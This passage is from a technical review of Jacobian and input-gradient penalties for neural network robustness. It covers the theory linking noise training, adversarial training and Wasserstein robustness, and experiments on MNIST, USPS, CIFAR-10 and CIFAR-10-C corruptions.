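where $\Delta y$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $y$ with respect to each input value. (Bishop prints an extra factor of ½ before $\Delta y$, but this has no effect on his result.)

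The derivation drops higher powers of the noise because $\eta$ is small. It also drops the term with $\Delta y$. Squared error is lowest when $y(x)$ equals the average target for inputs like $x$. At that minimum $y - t$ averages to zero, so the term vanishes up to higher powers of $\eta$, even if individual errors are large. This step needs plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. The remaining term, summed over all outputs, is $\frac{\eta^2}{2}\|J\|_F^2$. This is the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues with $\lambda = \eta^2$, except that it uses derivatives of the final outputs.

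Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, for which Bishop obtains a different penalty. He treats each output as a separate probability $y$ and finds that the squared derivative has a weight of $1/(y(1-y))$. In terms of the logit $a$ behind that probability, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y(1-y)\,\|\nabla_x a\|_2^2\,\big].$$

The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $(y-t)\nabla_x a$. If the network's probabilities are correct, $(y-t)^2$ averages to $y(1-y)$, so training on cross-entropy with noise penalises the squared input gradient with weight $\lambda = \eta^2/2$. Together, the two loss functions lead to the two penalties that researchers use.

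Bishop's penalty and double backpropagation no longer match when a network has almost memorised its training labels, because the input gradient of its loss nearly vanishes. If $y = 0.999$ and the label is 1, Bishop's formula gives a penalty a thousand times larger than double backpropagation does at the matching $\lambda$. Dropping the second derivatives is also doubtful here, because that step relies on an average over a large sample, and each image has only one label.

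In practice the noise is also too large for the expansion to be accurate. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. When they added noise to every training image, a standard deviation of 0.05 gave the best corruption accuracy. Over 3,072 input values, that gives a noise vector of length about 2.8. The network's loss was lowest on test images with slightly less noise than it was trained on, and higher on clean ones. If the loss under noise were the clean loss plus a positive penalty, it would have been lowest with no noise. The network had adapted to one noise level, which the small-noise theory cannot explain.

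### Small-radius adversarial training

Random noise rarely points in the direction that raises the loss most. An attacker chooses that direction, so the damage is of first order in the size of the change. If the perturbation $\delta$ may have a norm of at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*.$$

The star again marks the dual of the norm that measures the attack. This dual norm is the largest value of $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$ over all $\delta$ of norm one. It is the L2 norm for L2 attacks and the L1 norm for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value.

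If a model has two input values and the gradient of its loss with respect to them is $(3, -4)$, the best L2 attack of size $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is $(0.06, -0.08)$, which raises the loss by about 0.5. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.1 would use $(0.1, -0.1)$, which raises the loss by about 0.7.

Adversarial training with a small radius $\varepsilon$ is close to ordinary training with a gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive this for training on equal shares of clean and attacked images, which gives the penalty a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. They warn that higher-order terms could dominate at any finite radius, so they tested the approximation. They trained networks with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, some with L1 or L2 gradient penalties and some with one-step or seven-step attacks, and then attacked them with changes of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. At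 matching strengths, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had almost the same average gradient norm, vulnerability and clean accuracy. A network's average gradient norm was nearly enough to predict its vulnerability, whichever training method was used.

The choice of norm hardly mattered. Networks trained with a penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient also had gradients with a small L2 norm, and vice versa, because the two norms were nearly proportional across networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the norms are proportional when the entries of the gradient behave like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size.

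These results are good evidence for the first-order theory at a radius of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. The equivalence weakens at the more usual radius of 8/255, where Finlay and Oberman's penalised networks did much worse than adversarially trained ones.

The derivation also bounds the loss, not the error rate. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, cross-entropy on test images began to rise at around epoch 40, while test error kept falling until the end of training. Limiting the rise in loss may therefore protect accuracy by more or less than the formula suggests.

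### The worst nearby distribution

Distribution shift replaces the whole training distribution $P$ with another distribution $Q$, so the most relevant guarantee would cover every $Q$ close to $P$. The Wasserstein distance is a common measure of closeness. If $P$ is a heap of sand spread over all possible images, the distance is the least movement needed to reshape the heap into $Q$, counting both how much sand moves and how far. The version called $W_2$ measures movement by the root mean square of the distances moved. If half of the images move by 0.2 and the rest stay put, $W_2$ is at most $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.04} \approx 0.14$.

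For a small radius $r$, the worst expected loss over all distributions within that distance is

$$\sup_{W_2(Q,P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_P[L] + r\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2} + O(r^2).$$

The second term is the radius times the root mean square of the input gradient. The result assumes that only the images change and each keeps its label, so it doesn't cover shifts that make some classes more common.

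*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) proves that the worst-case distribution raises the average loss by at least $r$ times the root mean square norm of the input gradients, up to a higher-order remainder, where $r$ limits the root mean square distance that examples move. The proof moves each training example to one new place. Suppose two training images have input gradients with norms 1 and 7, so that the root mean square is 5, and $r = 0.1$. The most damaging shift moves each image along its own gradient by a distance proportional to that gradient's norm, which is 0.02 for the first and 0.14 for the second. The average loss then rises by $\frac{1}{2}(1 \times 0.02 + 7 \times 0.14) = 0.5$, which is $r$ times 5. An ordinary adversarial attack, which can move each image by up to 0.1, raises it by only 0.4. An adversary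 who can choose the whole distribution does more damage because it can move images farther where the loss is steeper.

*Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss that matches the exact value to first order. For $W_2$, the bound's remaining term depends on how fast the gradient can change. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the same gradient term for other versions of the distance, with a remainder of order $r^2$. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl et al., 2020) treats the gradient norm as the rate at which the worst-case loss starts to rise as the radius grows from zero.

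Only this one of the four derivations is directly about distribution shift. It covers fog, a new camera or anything else that changes the images, as long as the total change is small.

It does not quite justify the penalty as people use it, however. The theory has $r$ times the root mean square of the gradient, while double backpropagation adds $\lambda$ times its mean square. Comparing the slopes of the two terms shows that a given $\lambda$ corresponds to the radius

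$$r = 2\lambda\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a root mean square gradient of 1 gives a radius of 0.2. If training reduces the gradient to 0.1, the radius falls to 0.02. So at a fixed $\lambda$, the shifts that training is meant to protect against shrink as the network becomes flatter.

The first-order term also depends on which quantity one wants to keep low. Regret is the loss minus the lowest loss that any choice of weights could have reached on the shifted data, so it doesn't count shifts that make the task harder for every model. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) cites a result by Fiechtner and Blanchet that the first-order sensitivity of the regret is zero at the weights that minimise the ordinary training loss. Second-order terms then determine how the regret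 grows, and the size of the input gradient is no longer the leading term.

### How far corrupted images lie from clean ones

The expansions hold for small changes, so whether they apply to real corruptions depends on how large those corruptions are. Kireev and colleagues measured the average L2 distance between the clean and corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. They also trained networks on L2 attacks of different radii and recorded which radius gave the best accuracy on each corruption. The table shows nine of the fifteen corruptions. A best radius of 0 means ordinary training did best.

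| Corruption | Distance at severity 1 | Distance at severity 5 | Best training radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 2.98 | 0.1 |
| JPEG compression | 1.59 | 2.38 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 5.34 | 0.2 |
| Impulse noise | 3.08 | 8.20 | 0.5 |
| Elastic distortion | 7.37 | 4.76 | 0.05 |
| Frost | 6.86 | 10.26 | 0.05 |
| Contrast | 2.80 | 9.51 | 0 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 10.20 | 0 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 12.95 | 0 |

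Over all fifteen corruptions, the mean distance is about 3.0 at severity 1 and 6.9 at severity 5. The attack radius that gave the best average corruption accuracy was 0.1, so typical corruptions are 30 to 70 times larger than the most useful attack, and even the mildest blur is four times larger.

L2 distance is also a poor guide to how much a corruption matters. The mildest brightness change has an L2 length of 2.26, but this is only about 4% of the pixel range for each of the 3,072 values, which a person would barely notice. Elastic distortion gets closer to the original in L2 distance as its severity rises. Fog and brightness changes have about the same L2 length, but fog harms an ordinary network much more. A Wasserstein ball based on pixel distances would have to be huge to include images from a slightly brighter camera, and would then also include many changes that no camera makes.

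Over such distances, curvature can matter more than slope. Along a fixed direction, the loss after a step of length $t$ is roughly

$$L + gt + \tfrac{1}{2}ct^2,$$

with slope $g$ and curvature $c$. Let $g = 1$ and $c = 10$. At $t = 0.1$ the slope adds 0.1 and the curvature adds 0.05, so the slope is a fair guide. At $t = 3$, the average size of a mild corruption, the slope adds 3 and the curvature adds 45. (Real losses don't follow a parabola that far, but the first-order term is clearly no guide at such distances.)

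The curvature term overtakes the slope term at $t = 2g/c$, which is 0.2 in this example. If a penalty reduces the slope to 0.1 without changing the curvature, this happens at 0.02. Lowering the gradient therefore shortens the distance over which the slope term is larger than the curvature term.

With ReLU activations, the logits are linear within each of many small regions of input space, and the slope changes abruptly at the borders. A large corruption carries the image across many borders, into regions that may contain no training image and where training has never penalised the slope.

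### When the penalty favours the wrong feature

The direction of a shift matters even when the shift is small. The Frobenius and L2 norms treat all input directions alike, although some changes to the input should alter the prediction and others should not. This can cause problems when the data contain a misleading cue, a feature that predicts the label in training but not after the shift.

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let each input have two features. The core feature $x_1$ equals $y$ before and after the shift, and the misleading cue $x_2$ equals $3y$ in training. A linear classifier computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts its sign. The score's derivatives with respect to the input are the weights, so for linear models the Jacobian penalty is the same as weight decay, as Hoffman and colleagues note.

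If the score must be at least 1 in the right direction, then $w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1$. The smallest weights that satisfy this are $(0.1, 0.3)$, with a norm of 0.32. If the cue then reverses, the input becomes $(y, -3y)$ and the score becomes $(0.1 - 0.9)y = -0.8y$, so every answer is wrong. The weights $(1, 0)$ would still give a correct score of $y$ after the reversal. But their norm is 1, which makes their squared norm ten times larger, so minimising the penalty selects the weights that rely on the cue.

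This example is consistent with the margin theory. With the smaller weights, each training input is 3.2 units from the decision boundary, compared with 1 unit for the weights $(1, 0)$, so the classifier that relies on the cue is more robust to small changes. The reversal moves the input by 6 units, which is more than the guarantee covers.

Gradient descent from zero weights also moves along the direction $(1, 3)$, so the penalty isn't the only cause of the preference. But if training starts from $(1, 0)$, the initial weights are the sum of $(0.1, 0.3)$ and $(0.9, -0.3)$. The second part adds nothing to the score on any training example, so ordinary training would leave it unchanged. The penalty removes it, even though it is the part that protects against the reversal.

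If the sizes are swapped, so that the core feature is $3y$ and the cue is $y$, the penalty helps. The smallest weights are then $(0.3, 0.1)$, and the score is still $0.8y$ after the cue reverses. In this simple setting, the penalty puts more weight on whichever feature differs more between the classes. This suggests that it would discourage reliance on faint cues, such as a weak pattern in the pixels, and encourage reliance on strong ones, such as a background that fills most of the picture. Tests with real misleading cues are needed to show how far this carries over to deep networks.

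A penalty that weights directions differently can correct the preference, as *Shortcut Invariance* and *The Matching Principle* propose. In the original example, penalising $w_1^2 + 100w_2^2$ gives weights of about $(0.92, 0.03)$ and a score of about $0.83y$ after the reversal. But someone has to know in advance, or estimate from data, which direction carries the cue.

### Different inputs with the same features

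A constant function has a Jacobian of zero everywhere, but it is useless. The training loss rules out a completely constant network, but the network can still ignore some of the differences between inputs. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this feature collapse, where the network maps inputs that differ in important ways to the same features.

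One method for recognising unfamiliar inputs stores a typical feature vector for each class and treats an input as unfamiliar if its features are far from all of these vectors. The method fails if the network gives an unfamiliar input the features of a familiar class.

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it gives the same answer for $(1, 1000)$ as for $(1, 0)$, even though no training example is remotely like $(1, 1000)$. Whether this is a mistake depends on what $x_2$ means, which can't be determined from the training data alone. If $x_2$ is a blood test result, an extreme value should raise an alarm, but it shouldn't if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet.

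To preserve sensitivity, van Amersfoort and colleagues penalise gradients that are too small as well as gradients that are too large:

$$\lambda\,\Big(\big\|\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c\big\|_2^2 - 1\Big)^2,$$

where $K_c$ measures how close the features are to those of class $c$. They compared this with a one-sided penalty, which applies only when the squared norm exceeds 1. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the network with the two-sided penalty was confident near the training points and uncertain elsewhere. The one-sided penalty gave clearly worse results. They call their own explanation speculative, because the penalty keeps the gradient from vanishing but has no effect on directions at right angles to it, along which the network could still collapse.

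Collapse can help or harm a classifier under distribution shift. Robustness to fog requires giving a foggy photograph and a clear one the same features, and van Amersfoort and colleagues agree that collapse can improve accuracy. It does harm when the discarded difference becomes important after the shift. A small gradient is consistent with both outcomes.

### Effects beyond the penalised region

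Defenders of local methods can reply that changing a function near the training images may also change it far away. Their best example is small-radius adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues trained networks on attacks of length 0.1, and these networks were on average more accurate than ordinary ones on corruptions dozens of times larger.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain how this can happen when the corruption is random noise. For a linear classifier, the distance $d$ from an image to the decision boundary and the error rate $\mu$ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ determine each other:

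$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away. A typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 long, more than twenty times as far, but nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. Only the component that points towards the boundary can cause an error, and its standard deviation is just 0.1. Moving the boundary from 0.23 to 0.31 would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, so a tiny local change has a large effect on distant images.

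Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most images in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests came close to this relation. They also cite the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not require linearity. If a network misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Pushing errors further from the noisy copies therefore forces the error rate in noise to fall. However, the theorem concerns the distance from noisy images to errors, whereas a gradient penalty normally acts at clean images.

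One exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small attacks but was no better under noise because it was far from linear. Another was on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training made accuracy much worse under heavy fog and low contrast. These corruptions change all the pixels in a coordinated way, so the argument that most of a random vector runs parallel to the boundary doesn't apply to them. The drop in accuracy may be partly because they also shrink the differences between pixels, and a flatter network needs larger differences to separate the classes.

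It is also unclear how much of this evidence from adversarial training applies to the gradient penalty. By the first-order theory, the two should be nearly the same at a radius of 0.1, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues confirmed this when they measured vulnerability to small attacks. But when Kireev and colleagues compared them on common corruptions, the gradient penalty achieved less than half of adversarial training's gain in accuracy. The two groups used different networks, which may explain some of the disagreement. The two methods may also have the same effect close to the training images but differ further out, where the first-order expansion no longer constrains them. Only experiments on shifted data can settle whether the penalty helps at those distances.

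## Early experiments: random noise and a change of digit dataset

Hoffman and colleagues were the first to promote the penalty as a general way to make networks robust, and they tested it mainly on random noise, the kind of shift that best suits the theory. They trained networks on clean images, then tested them on noisy images, adversarial attacks and digits from a different dataset. The penalty clearly helped against noise on small images, but they saw no such benefit on ImageNet. On the new digits, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

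### Noisy digits

Their main network was a modernised LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from 1998. They trained it on all 60,000 MNIST training images, five times for each method, and reported 95% confidence intervals. They compared the penalty with weight decay and with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step. They also trained networks with all three.

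Hoffman and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 because this gave good results on clean images and on white noise, the same noise they used in their main test. For weight decay and dropout, they copied the usual settings from other implementations. They tuned only the penalty for noise, so the comparison is somewhat biased in its favour.

The table gives accuracy in percent and the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The USPS column shows how the MNIST networks did on the new digits. The CIFAR-10 columns are for a larger convolutional network.

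| Training method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST Jacobian norm | USPS accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9 ± 0.1 | 32.9 ± 3.3 | 80.4 ± 0.7 | 76.8 ± 0.4 | 115.1 ± 1.8 |
| Weight decay | 99.2 ± 0.1 | 4.6 ± 0.2 | 83.3 ± 0.8 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 29.4 ± 0.5 |
| Dropout | 98.6 ± 0.1 | 21.5 ± 2.3 | 81.9 ± 1.4 | 80.7 ± 0.4 | 184.2 ± 4.8 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 1.1 ± 0.1 | 81.3 ± 0.9 | 75.4 ± 0.2 | 4.0 ± 0.0 |
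| All three | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 1.2 ± 0.0 | 85.7 ± 1.0 | 78.6 ± 0.2 | 5.2 ± 0.0 |

The penalty made the network much flatter but barely changed its accuracy on clean MNIST digits. When the training set had only ten images of each digit, accuracy was 84.5% with the penalty, 84.3% with weight decay and 83.3% with neither. All three methods together reached 86.3%.

For the noise test, Hoffman and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel and clipped the result to the range from black to white. The penalised network stayed more accurate than the networks with weight decay, dropout or no regularisation. They plotted the results without giving numerical values, so the exact size of the difference is hard to state.

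The result is what the first-order theory predicts. If every entry of the noise vector $\epsilon$ is independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the logits move by about $J\epsilon$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\epsilon\|_2^2 = \sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

The penalty therefore reduces the Jacobian norm, which determines how far weak noise moves the logits on average. For noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ on the scale of the network's inputs, the typical movement is 3.3 when the norm is 32.9 and 0.11 when it is 1.1. Accuracy may improve by a much smaller factor, because the penalty can also shrink the correct class's lead over the other classes.

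The noise in the experiment differs slightly from that in the formula, because clipping removes the negative half of the noise on black pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image. At $\sigma = 0.25$ this brightens the black background by 0.1 on average, on a scale where white is 1. The penalised network therefore handled a slight brightening as well as random speckle.

Success against this noise is good evidence that the penalty works as intended, at least on small images. It is much weaker evidence that the penalty helps against blur or fog, which change pixels in a coordinated way. Hoffman and colleagues mention occlusion as another natural form of damage but didn't test it.

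They also left out an obvious competitor, training on noisy images. Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, in *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*. It made their convolutional network more robust to noise, but accuracy on clean images fell from 91.0% to about 84%. A penalty that gave the same protection without reducing clean accuracy would be useful, but neither group compared the two methods directly.

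Hoffman and colleagues report that the penalty also protected MNIST networks against attacks better than adversarial training did. But their adversarial training used one-step attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.01 of its range, whereas one of the test attacks could change it by up to 32/255, more than twelve times as much. Stronger adversarial training would have made the comparison fairer. Larger values of $\lambda$ generally made the networks more robust, and could typically double the distance needed to fool a network before its accuracy on clean images fell much.

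### From MNIST to USPS

The second kind of shift is a change of dataset. Hoffman and colleagues trained networks on MNIST alone and tested them on USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits from American mail. They enlarged the 2,007 USPS test images from 16 by 16 pixels to MNIST's 28 by 28.

The penalty raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.3%, the smallest gain of the three methods and equal to about 18 more images classified correctly. If the training runs are independent, the gain is 0.9 ± 1.1 points, an interval that includes zero. Dropout's gain of 1.5 ± 1.6 points is also uncertain. Only weight decay, which gained 2.9 ± 1.1 points, shows a clear benefit on its own. These intervals cover only the variation between training runs, not the added uncertainty from the choice of USPS digits.

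Hoffman and colleagues call the results "preliminary evidence" that each of the three methods helps on a new domain. That is reasonable for weight decay but overstates the evidence for the penalty.

Using all three methods gave the best result, 85.7%, but the experiment did not test weight decay and dropout together without the penalty, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. The gains from each method alone add up to 5.3 points, exactly the gain of the combination. If gains simply added, weight decay and dropout would reach 84.8% together and the penalty would supply the last 0.9 points. But regularisers often overlap in what they do or strengthen each other's effects, so the penalty's true share could be larger or smaller.

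The penalised network's Jacobian norm was about a quarter of that of the network trained with weight decay, but its accuracy on USPS was 2.0 percentage points lower. If flatness around MNIST images mattered most for accuracy on USPS, the penalised network should have done best. Weight decay probably helps in some way that the Jacobian norm doesn't measure.

USPS is also an easy test of a change of domain. *Contrastively Smoothed Class Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes the gap between MNIST and USPS as relatively small and the gap between MNIST and SVHN as large. SVHN consists of house numbers cropped from street photographs, with coloured backgrounds and sometimes several digits in one image. In a standard benchmark, used for example in *Neuron Coverage-Guided Domain Generalization* (2021), models are trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN, USPS and two other digit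 sets. Hoffman and colleagues used only one of these four test sets, USPS.

Part of this small shift may come from how they resized the images. An MNIST digit fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels with a margin around it, while a USPS digit nearly fills its frame, so enlarging the whole USPS image to 28 by 28 pixels makes the digit bigger than the ones the network was trained on. Levi and colleagues instead fitted the USPS digits into the 20-by-20 box before testing. With dropout, their convolutional network reached 83.8 ± 4.6% and their fully connected network 87.5 ± 1.2%. Their networks were also different, so the resizing may not account for all of the difference from the earlier 81.9%.

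Levi and colleagues' results show that the ranking of methods can depend heavily on the network, though they did not test the Jacobian penalty. Their method feeds random numbers into the layers through trainable weights during training. In its strongest form, with noise in every layer, it reached 89.7 ± 2.0% on USPS with the convolutional network, well above dropout, but only 83.3 ± 1.4% with the fully connected network, about four points below dropout. The Jacobian penalty came last of three regularisers on one LeNet, and that result could be just as specific to the network.

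### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Hoffman and colleagues used ResNet-18 and the convolutional network in the table, and kept $\lambda$ at 0.01 without retuning it. The penalty made both networks more robust to white noise. This partly answers the worry about tuning, because the researchers had not chosen $\lambda$ for CIFAR-10 noise.

This time the penalty lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on clean images, from 76.8% to 75.4%, while dropout raised it to 80.7%. Using all three methods gave 78.6%, 2.1 points less than dropout alone. Dropout also increased the Jacobian norm from 115 to 184, so the network with the best clean accuracy also had the largest norm. The penalty was more useful with little data. At 30 training images per class, it raised accuracy from 26.6% to 30.0%, though dropout still did slightly better, at 31.4%.

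The loss on the full dataset may be partly due to the untuned $\lambda$, because the same value does not make the penalty equally strong on both datasets. Facebook's *jacobian regularizer*, the code released with the study, takes derivatives with respect to the preprocessed pixels. Preprocessing divides MNIST pixel values by 0.3081 and multiplies CIFAR-10 pixel values by 2. The squared Jacobian norm with respect to the original pixels therefore has a weight of $0.3081^2\lambda \approx 0.095\lambda$ on MNIST and $0.5^2\lambda = 0.25\lambda$ on CIFAR-10. If the experiments followed this convention, the penalty was about 2.6 times stronger on CIFAR-10.

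Tuning does seem to matter. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* tested five values of $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a larger convolutional network. With the best value, the same Frobenius-norm penalty raised average clean accuracy from 88.6% to 90.2%. The penalty therefore need not reduce accuracy as it did in the earlier experiment.

The noise result did not hold on ImageNet, a harder test. Hoffman and colleagues trained ResNet-18 once without the penalty and once at each of three strengths, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001. The penalty made the network more robust to adversarial attacks but, to their surprise, gave "no visible improvement" against white noise. They guessed that the network was already robust to such noise without the penalty, and left the question open.

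Their guess is possible but not very satisfying. Every network fails when the noise is strong enough, and a useful penalty should raise the noise level at which this happens, even in a network that copes well with mild noise. Ordinary ImageNet networks also aren't especially robust to image corruption in general, as ResNet-50's poor relative mCE on ImageNet-C shows.

Another explanation is that the penalty was too weak. The largest $\lambda$ was a tenth of the value used for the smaller datasets, although the strengths aren't directly comparable because the ImageNet penalty sums over a thousand logits instead of ten. The better results under attack show that the penalty changed the network, but attacks search for the most sensitive direction, so the effect of a mild penalty could appear there first. Each setting was run only once, so random variation could also have hidden a small gain.

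Stronger penalties on the same network, and repeated runs at noise levels where the unpenalised network clearly fails, would help to separate these explanations. Until then, the missing gain seriously limits the claim of general robustness, because white noise is the shift that the derivations cover best and ImageNet was the largest and most realistic dataset in the study.

### Later tests of the same claims

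Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the USPS comparison or the ImageNet noise test as of December 2026. The code from Facebook includes only one example, which trains a fully connected network on clean MNIST, so anyone repeating the tests on shifted data has to rebuild them.

*Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022), the closest later test of the noise claim, found little benefit. The researchers trained LeNet on Fashion-MNIST and on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They compared the Frobenius penalty with spectral norm penalties, weight decay and ordinary training, using five networks for each. They then added clipped white noise to the validation images, much as in the MNIST experiment, and measured how far each network's accuracy fell from its accuracy on the clean images. They reported "not a large difference in robustness" between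 the methods.

This doesn't flatly contradict the MNIST result. The 2022 study chose $\lambda$ by the loss on clean validation images, whereas Hoffman and colleagues took noise into account. The best value for clean images may be too small to protect much against noise. The two studies also measured different things. On KMNIST the Frobenius penalty raised clean accuracy from 94.4% to 96.4%, so if noise lowered both networks' accuracy equally, the penalised network would stay about two points ahead without being any more resistant to noise.

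The same experiments complicate the geometric argument for the penalty. Hoffman and colleagues showed cross-sections of the input space in which the penalised network had larger regions of constant prediction around test images, and took this as a sign of robustness. The later study measured the distance to the nearest change of prediction in random directions, for between 8,000 and 9,000 images per dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, the Jacobian penalties enlarged the regions on average. On KMNIST, all the regularisers gave regions of similar size, although some networks withstood attacks much better than others. Weight decay gave large regions there but poor protection against attacks. Distances in random directions roughly measure robustness to noise, and they can easily miss the rare direction that an attacker would find.

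MathWorks' *Train Robust Deep Learning Network with Jacobian Regularization*, a small demonstration by a software company, reports a more favourable result. It replaces up to half of the pixels in digit images with random grey values. The penalised network was slightly less accurate than the unpenalised one on clean images but more accurate on noisy ones. This shows that the effect can occur, but the comparison uses only one network of each kind and one penalty strength, $\lambda = 1$, so it doesn't show how reliable the effect is.

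More recent work mostly studies other questions. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) uses MNIST again but tests adversarial attacks. Without a penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was 12.6 points. The penalty generally narrowed this gap, but at a very low strength the gap was slightly wider.

*Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) adds a Jacobian penalty to a world model, a network that learns to predict how an agent's surroundings will change. When images were noisy, agents using the penalised model earned higher average rewards over five trials than agents without the penalty, at every noise level tested. This supports the idea that the penalty helps against image noise, though the setting differs from classifying single images because prediction errors can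 build up from one step to the next.

In 2026, *DREG* compared six training methods, including an input-gradient penalty, on fully connected networks. On the datasets it groups as "messy", the input-gradient penalty averaged 74.61%, compared with 74.42% without regularisation and 75.19% for the study's proposed layer-wise penalty. These averages are weak evidence about performance on noisy images, because the "messy" version of MNIST has wrong labels on 40% of its training examples but unaltered pixels. The study adds input noise only to heart recordings, where the noise has ten times the power of the signal.

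## Experiments on common image corruptions

White noise, the main test in the early experiments, resembles only three of the fifteen corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Kireev and colleagues tested a gradient penalty on all fifteen, alongside adversarial training and training on noisy images. The penalty raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.7 percentage points, less than half as much as adversarial training did. Nearly all of the penalty's gain came from the noise corruptions. On foggy and low-contrast images, the penalised network did worse than an ordinary one.

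### Five ways to train one network

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with each method. The only standard augmentations were random flips and crops, because richer ones can resemble the test corruptions. They penalised the input gradient, as in double backpropagation.

Each method has one main setting: the penalty strength, the amount of noise or the attack radius. For each method, the reported results use whichever of several values gave the highest accuracy on the fifteen test corruptions. This inflates the results, because the best value may have won partly by chance, and because someone deploying a model doesn't have the corrupted test images in advance. As a check, the radius for adversarial training was also chosen using the benchmark's four spare corruptions, and on CIFAR-10 this gave the same radius.

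They did not repeat this check for the gradient penalty, and their list of the values they tried omits it. Its result could therefore be slightly too high, or too low if they missed the best strength. Any overestimate is probably small, because corruption accuracy for adversarial training varied by only half a point between radii of 0.08 and 0.2.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The four middle rows are averages of the figures for single corruptions. Adversarial training used L2 attacks with a radius of 0.1.

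| Test images | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Noise on every image | Noise on half the images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Noise (3 types) | 52.9 | 69.6 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 81.6 |
| Blur (4 types) | 74.8 | 76.9 | 75.7 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Weather (4 types) | 86.3 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| Digital (4 types) | 79.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
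| All 15 corruptions | 74.6 | 78.3 | 80.5 | 85.0 | 83.4 |

The paper's breakdown by severity gives the penalty 78.8% instead of 78.3%. Each figure is the correct average of its own table, so the two probably come from different training runs. The difference doesn't affect the ranking.

The penalty and adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by similar amounts, 1.7 and 1.5 points, but adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8.8 points. Adversarial training is also unlikely to be slower, because with single-step attacks each batch needed four passes through the network, compared with five for double backpropagation. It lengthened the run from 0.8 to 1.3 hours. These small radii don't need attacks with several steps, so the usual argument for replacing adversarial training with a gradient penalty to save compute doesn't apply.

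Adversarial training improved corruption accuracy only when the radius was small. With attacks that change each pixel value by up to 1/255, accuracy was 82.7%. At 8/255, the usual size in work on adversarial robustness, it was 73.8%, slightly below that of ordinary training. Several earlier studies concluded that adversarial training doesn't help with corruptions, but they tested networks trained to resist large attacks. A gradient penalty tuned to resist attacks may also be too strong to help with corruptions.

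Data augmentation did better. AugMix combines several randomly altered versions of each training image, and a consistency term penalises the network when its predictions for the original and the altered versions differ. With both, the network reached 88.6% on corrupted images and 95.0% on clean ones, a gain of 14 points on corrupted images with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The consistency term contributed 2 of those points. Like a gradient penalty, it discourages changes in the output, but it compares predictions for different versions of an image instead of measuring the slope at one image. Some of AugMix's alterations resemble test corruptions. For example, reducing the number of colour levels looks a little like JPEG compression.

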